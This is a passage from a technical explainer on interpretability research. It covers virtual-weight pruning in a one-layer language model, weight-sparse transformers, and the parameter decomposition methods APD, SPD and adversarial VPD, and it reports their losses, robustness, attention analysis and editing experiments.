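The complete model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability. Removing 70 percent of the virtual weights therefore loses about 0.2 percent of the model's improvement over guessing, and removing 85 percent loses about 1.4 percent. Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results. But the remaining 15 percent is still 17 times the number of weights in the original model. Keeping only 1 percent, which is close to the original number, made the model perform much worse.

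A better ranking would probably not help much, because so many of the weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average and 12.7 percent had no effect. Some of the helpful ones may have a positive average only by chance, but tens of percent were helpful by a statistically significant margin. At that rate, the whole single-layer model would have tens of millions of helpful weights.

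But most of the benefit comes from far fewer weights. In the sample, 2.4 percent of the weights accounted for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent accounted for 99 percent. For the whole model, these shares correspond to about 8 million and 45 million weights. The researchers caution that they calculated total helpfulness by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and that removing many at once could have a different effect.

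Turner and colleagues think the model stayed dense because tokens and latents are the wrong units for describing its connections. For example, the model might have learned the single rule that tokens that end a word are usually followed by tokens that begin one. If each of these two groups has 1,000 tokens, the rule appears as a million separate token-to-token weights. Removing interference can't simplify these weights, because all of them are helpful.

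The transcoder may add to the problem because some of its latents are polysemantic. The four attention heads may be polysemantic too. Turner and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to face similar interference in the virtual weights between its components.

### Training networks to have fewer connections

Training a network with few connections also avoids a dense table. Gao's team at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing the vast majority of a transformer's weights to be zero. The circuits for individual tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Many of their neurons had simple meanings, such as how deeply a list is nested. But the sparse models are different networks, so their circuits don't explain an existing dense model. The team hopes to explain existing models by tying a sparse model's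 activations to those of a dense one.

Drori instead keeps the original model and trains a sparsely connected substitute for it. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, each virtual weight between latents has a switch that can be turned off during training, and a penalty limits how many stay on. Drori called the preliminary results moderately encouraging.

A small circuit with a low loss may not be the one the network uses. Drori later replicated the work on weight-sparse transformers in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and reported evidence that pruning could "find" circuits that were not really present in the original model. This is also a reason to be cautious about pruned tables of virtual weights. Each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so deleting a single virtual weight has no equivalent in the original model, and the pruned table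 describes a new model that behaves similarly.

### Extracting information from the weights

These studies weaken the premise that researchers can extract the missing information from the weights. Arora and colleagues could find the important connections in small networks with known features. In the one-layer language model, researchers could discard most of the virtual weights, but tens of millions remained. Calculating effectiveness or helpfulness for every connection in a large model takes too much computation.

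The premise also conflicts with the reason for wanting the weights. Greater overlap between features strengthens the case for looking beyond individual neurons, but it also makes the weights harder to read.

The weights are not enough on their own either. The virtual weight connecting "IN" to "utions" looks like any other large one. The researchers recognised it as interference because they knew how often "utions" follows "IN". Both of their measures also require running the model on text. They used about 537 million tokens to measure effectiveness, and about a billion tokens for each random sample of weights to measure helpfulness.

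Interference weights are particularly hard to distinguish from meaningful weights when features are rare, and rare features seemed to be the best reason to study weights. Suppose a connection between two latents matters only once in ten billion tokens. In a sample of a billion tokens, the two latents will probably never be active together, so the connection will look just like an interference weight. Activating the first latent artificially and watching the second wouldn't distinguish them either, because interference weights are real connections in the network and would also pass on the signal.

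## Splitting trained weights into separate mechanisms

Virtual weights depend on feature directions that usually come from recorded activations. Parameter decomposition instead starts by splitting the weights into components, each of which should do one job in the network, and then derives the feature directions from them.

### Components that add up to the weights

Suppose a small network, like the 2022 toy model, compresses the values for French, dogs and code into two numbers and then rebuilds them. The columns of its weight matrix are the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). One can write this matrix as the sum of three components, each with one of these columns and zeros elsewhere.

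For a text with a French value of 2, the whole matrix gives 2, 0 and 0 after ReLU removes the interference. The French component alone gives the same values even before ReLU. The network therefore needs only the French component for this text, and weakening or removing the other two doesn't change the output.

Braun and colleagues, who introduced the approach in January 2025, look for components that meet three requirements:

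- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey, one of the method's inventors, explains that if components didn't have to be simple, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other requirements.

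The number of components can exceed the number of dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would return at most two pieces in this example, so it could not separate the three features.

### From attributions to random ablations

The method of January 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with random components and repeats three steps:

1. It runs the network on some inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
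2. It runs the network again with only the components that contribute most. The researcher chooses their number in advance.
3. It adjusts the components to reduce three losses: the difference between their sum and the original weights, the difference between the two outputs, and the complexity of the components in use.

APD measures complexity by approximating the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions the matrix can write to. A rank-one matrix, like each component in the example, reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction.

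In toy models with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10, APD found a component for every feature. The components had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with the true feature directions, but were about 7 to 11 percent too short. APD also found a component for each of the 100 functions in the network with 50 neurons, although some components carried part of a second function. That network's advantage later turned out to come from a leak through its direct path, so it is a weaker test of superposition than it seemed. When the 50 neurons were split across two layers, APD found components that spanned both, but it made more errors.

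APD used so much memory and needed so much tuning that it was only practical on toy models. It was especially sensitive to the chosen number of active components. It also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

Testing only the chosen components also leaves a loophole, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a lookup table. Each text gets a made-up component that produces the right output on that text. One more component, which no text needs, makes them all sum exactly to the original weights. Each text then needs only one component, but the components reveal nothing about how the network works.

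*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) closed this loophole with random ablations, which remove all or part of a component. The method (SPD) trains small auxiliary networks to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Removing any part of a component should change the output if g is 1 and leave it unchanged if g is 0. During training, SPD multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes g towards zero.

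The lookup table fails this test because the test partly switches on the components invented for other texts, and these spoil the output. The test also exposes components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

SPD also saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one matrix of the same size can be stored as 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. But SPD splits a mechanism that spans several matrices into separate subcomponents, which researchers then have to group.

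SPD found the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models without shrinking them. It also found the known mechanisms in two harder models where APD struggled. Christensen's team then applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, however, nobody had tested SPD's components under the worst possible ablations, only under random ones.

### Searching for the worst ablations

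When they made this check on their own SPD-style decompositions, they found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the output worse than random. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training and adjusts the subcomponents to withstand them. Its loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
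|---|---|---|
| adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the worst ablations found | 0.5 |
| stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random ablations | 0.5 |
| importance | the total importance of all subcomponents on each token | 0.0002 |
| frequency | subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| difference | the squared difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights | 10 million |

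The coefficients differ so much because the terms have different scales. Any remaining difference between the sum and the original weights becomes an extra component, which VPD always treats as unimportant and includes in the ablations.

The frequency term is new, and is included because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs, such as one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. Splitting the matrix in two would not reduce the importance term, because one half is important whenever the original was. It would reduce the frequency term, which multiplies the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important, s, by log₂(1 + s). This term is 9,967 for one subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens, but totals 8,969 for two that are important on 500 each.

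Superposition makes it difficult to decide how hard to search for inactive circuits whose removal changes the output. Suppose the active circuit contributes a signal of 1, and 1,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. The inactive circuits' errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. An unrestricted search could remove all the circuits that subtract, and the remaining 500 or so would add about 5, five times the signal. The decomposition would then fail the test even if it had separated the circuits correctly.

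VPD's evaluation therefore has to use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition needs to be.

### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

They applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed the 24 matrices inside the layers, which contain 28 million of these weights, and left out the table that converts tokens to vectors and back. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972 of them, where a subcomponent counts as used if its average importance is above one millionth. On average, 205 were important for each token.

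The original model's loss is 2.71, and using all the subcomponents together gives 2.72. Using only the subcomponents that are important on each token gives 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The selected subcomponents therefore leave out part of what the model learned after that point.

They also leave the model vulnerable to harmful ablations found by the search. The table gives the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 67 if all the model's weight matrices are set to zero.

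| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

These ablations affect only subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant. Some of the damage may come from harmless interference, as in the example with 1,000 circuits, and some from mistakes in the decomposition. The experiment can't distinguish these two causes, although Bushnaq and colleagues suspect much greater robustness is possible.

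They also varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, or from about 19,000 to 156,000. Each time, about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens, which is a different count from the 9,972 above. In transcoders, the number of active latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. 57 percent of the latents in a small transcoder dictionary had more than one match in a large one, compared with 2.7 percent for VPD.

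This is good evidence that VPD avoids the splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. But the count partly depends on the investigators' choices, because a smaller coefficient for the frequency term tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with more meanings.

The subcomponents also change from run to run. The researchers trained VPD from different random starting values and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, or 0.61 for a type whose latents write to several layers. Transcoders trained, like VPD, to preserve the model's final output scored 0.35 to 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a subcomponent belongs to one valid division of the weights but is not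 necessarily a unit of the network's own structure.

### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers replaced all four of the model's neuron layers with sparse substitutes and measured how much the loss rose. For the same number of active pieces, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did. This held for three ways of counting the pieces. The counting method matters because one VPD subcomponent covers only part of a layer.

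However, the researchers had trained VPD on the model's final output, while they had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

These transcoders did well only under the conditions of their training. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they instead received the output of earlier transcoders, which contained errors. Those trained on input with errors raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received clean input. They had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the layers. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions.

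VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders on a test of interpretability, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. In the test, a language model had to find the one example among five that did not activate a given subcomponent or latent.

### Attention across several heads

Goodfire, which employs half of the researchers, describes attention as "one of the most persistent bottlenecks in mechanistic interpretability". An attention head determines which earlier tokens to take information from. It computes a query from the current token's activation and a key from each earlier token's activation, then gives more attention to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. A layer has several heads, and one behaviour can be spread across all of them.

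VPD splits the query and key matrices of all heads together. The attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. Each pair contributes the product of the query subcomponent's reading, the key subcomponent's reading, and the strength of the link between them. The link strengths come from the weights and depend on the head and on the distance between the tokens.

In the model's second layer, VPD found only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which gives 720 pairs per head. The virtual weights of the smaller one-layer model had about 26 million token and position pairs per head. The models and units differ, but the contrast suggests that suitable units can greatly shorten a table of connections.

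Two of the subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, direct attention to the most recent tokens. They interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here". This is because the weights link it strongly to two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there". After "she", neither key subcomponent is active, so the query subcomponent has little effect on attention. This mechanism is crude, since it also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

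### Circuits that are too small

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents it depends on. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Removing all but six subcomponents raises this to 0.895. One group carries information about gender forward from "princess", and another responds to the verb "lost".

The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else, so they are an incomplete explanation. When the other subcomponents are ablated adversarially, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. When the researchers required the circuit to withstand such ablations, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the worst ablations they found still lowered the probability to 0.443.

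This search may have been tuned to a single sentence, which the shared ablations were meant to prevent. A second example provides evidence that doesn't depend on the search. When the model has to close an angle bracket, it gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. In the full model, removing the circuit's attention output subcomponents in the second layer at that position lowers the probability to 0.015. In a run that used only the circuit's subcomponents, removing the same ones left it close to 1. Running a circuit on its own can therefore hide the importance of parts that the full model needs.

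Training a network so that most of its weights are zero, as Gao's team did in 2025, makes its connections easier to trace. But Drori presents evidence that pruning such networks can still find circuits absent from the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the research on circuits has the same weakness, because it tests a circuit by removing everything else at once.

The 150 subcomponents are not a complete explanation either. The researchers connected them with gradients, which measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another on this sentence but not how they combine at the neurons. One can't calculate the model's output from the resulting diagram without running the model.

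### Mechanisms in constant use

Parameter decomposition looks for components that are unnecessary for some inputs, so it could have trouble with mechanisms that are always in use. This would be a serious limitation if the most important mechanisms, such as those for planning or deception, were active on a large share of tokens.

VPD can find a mechanism that is in use on nearly every token. For example, it found the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, which are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. Mechanisms are hard to separate when several in the same layer are all in use on every token, because their patterns of use are then the same.

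In Bushnaq's example of a network that draws animals, a subcomponent for each species should fail VPD's ablation test, because partly switching on "elephant" would distort a drawing of a giraffe. But if every drawing depends on all fifty attributes, fifty mixtures of the attributes would have the same importance and frequency losses as the attributes themselves, so VPD would not necessarily find the attributes.

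### Editing and fine-tuning

If a subcomponent does one job, editing it should change that job. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its writing direction to make the model predict the letter "o" next, which completes a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA balanced the intended change against side effects better than the edit did. With ten examples, it did better on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers chose this task because the model has a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result shows only that such edits are possible.

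They also propose using subcomponents to study fine-tuning. One could describe each training step as strengthening, weakening or altering existing subcomponents, or decompose only the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Either approach might show what the model learned, but they report no experiments on this.

### What the weights added

None of these results clearly requires the weights. In the toy models of superposition, sparse features appear as directions in the activations, so recordings can reveal them too. The analysis of attention is more likely to need the weights, since earlier methods had not satisfactorily separated behaviours spread over several heads. The weights made that problem easier, but the activations may still contain the information. The effect of the two subcomponents for recent tokens also appears in recorded attention patterns.

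The stable number of subcomponents is also hard to attribute only to splitting the original weights. VPD differs from transcoders both in splitting those weights and in training against ablations, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the stability.

VPD also relies heavily on activations. It trains an auxiliary network on the language model's activations at all 24 matrices to predict which subcomponents are important. Based on its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model itself.

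The results also don't depend on the model having more features than dimensions. The second layer used 848 subcomponents, 386 in the four attention matrices and 462 in the other two. No matrix in that layer therefore needed more than 768, the number of perpendicular pieces that standard singular value decomposition can split each one into. The first and last layers used 3,709 and 3,472 subcomponents. Some of their matrices may exceed 768, but the totals could also be reached without any doing so, since six matrices can be split into 4,608 perpendicular pieces. These counts don't rule out superposition, because the subcomponents may still overlap and different matrices share the same activations. The decomposition also left out the token table, where 50,277 tokens must share 768 dimensions.

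Rare mechanisms would be the clearest case for using the weights, but VPD learns which subcomponents are important from about 13 billion tokens of text. If a mechanism never mattered in any of that text, its weights would end up among the subcomponents that VPD treats as unimportant, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest.
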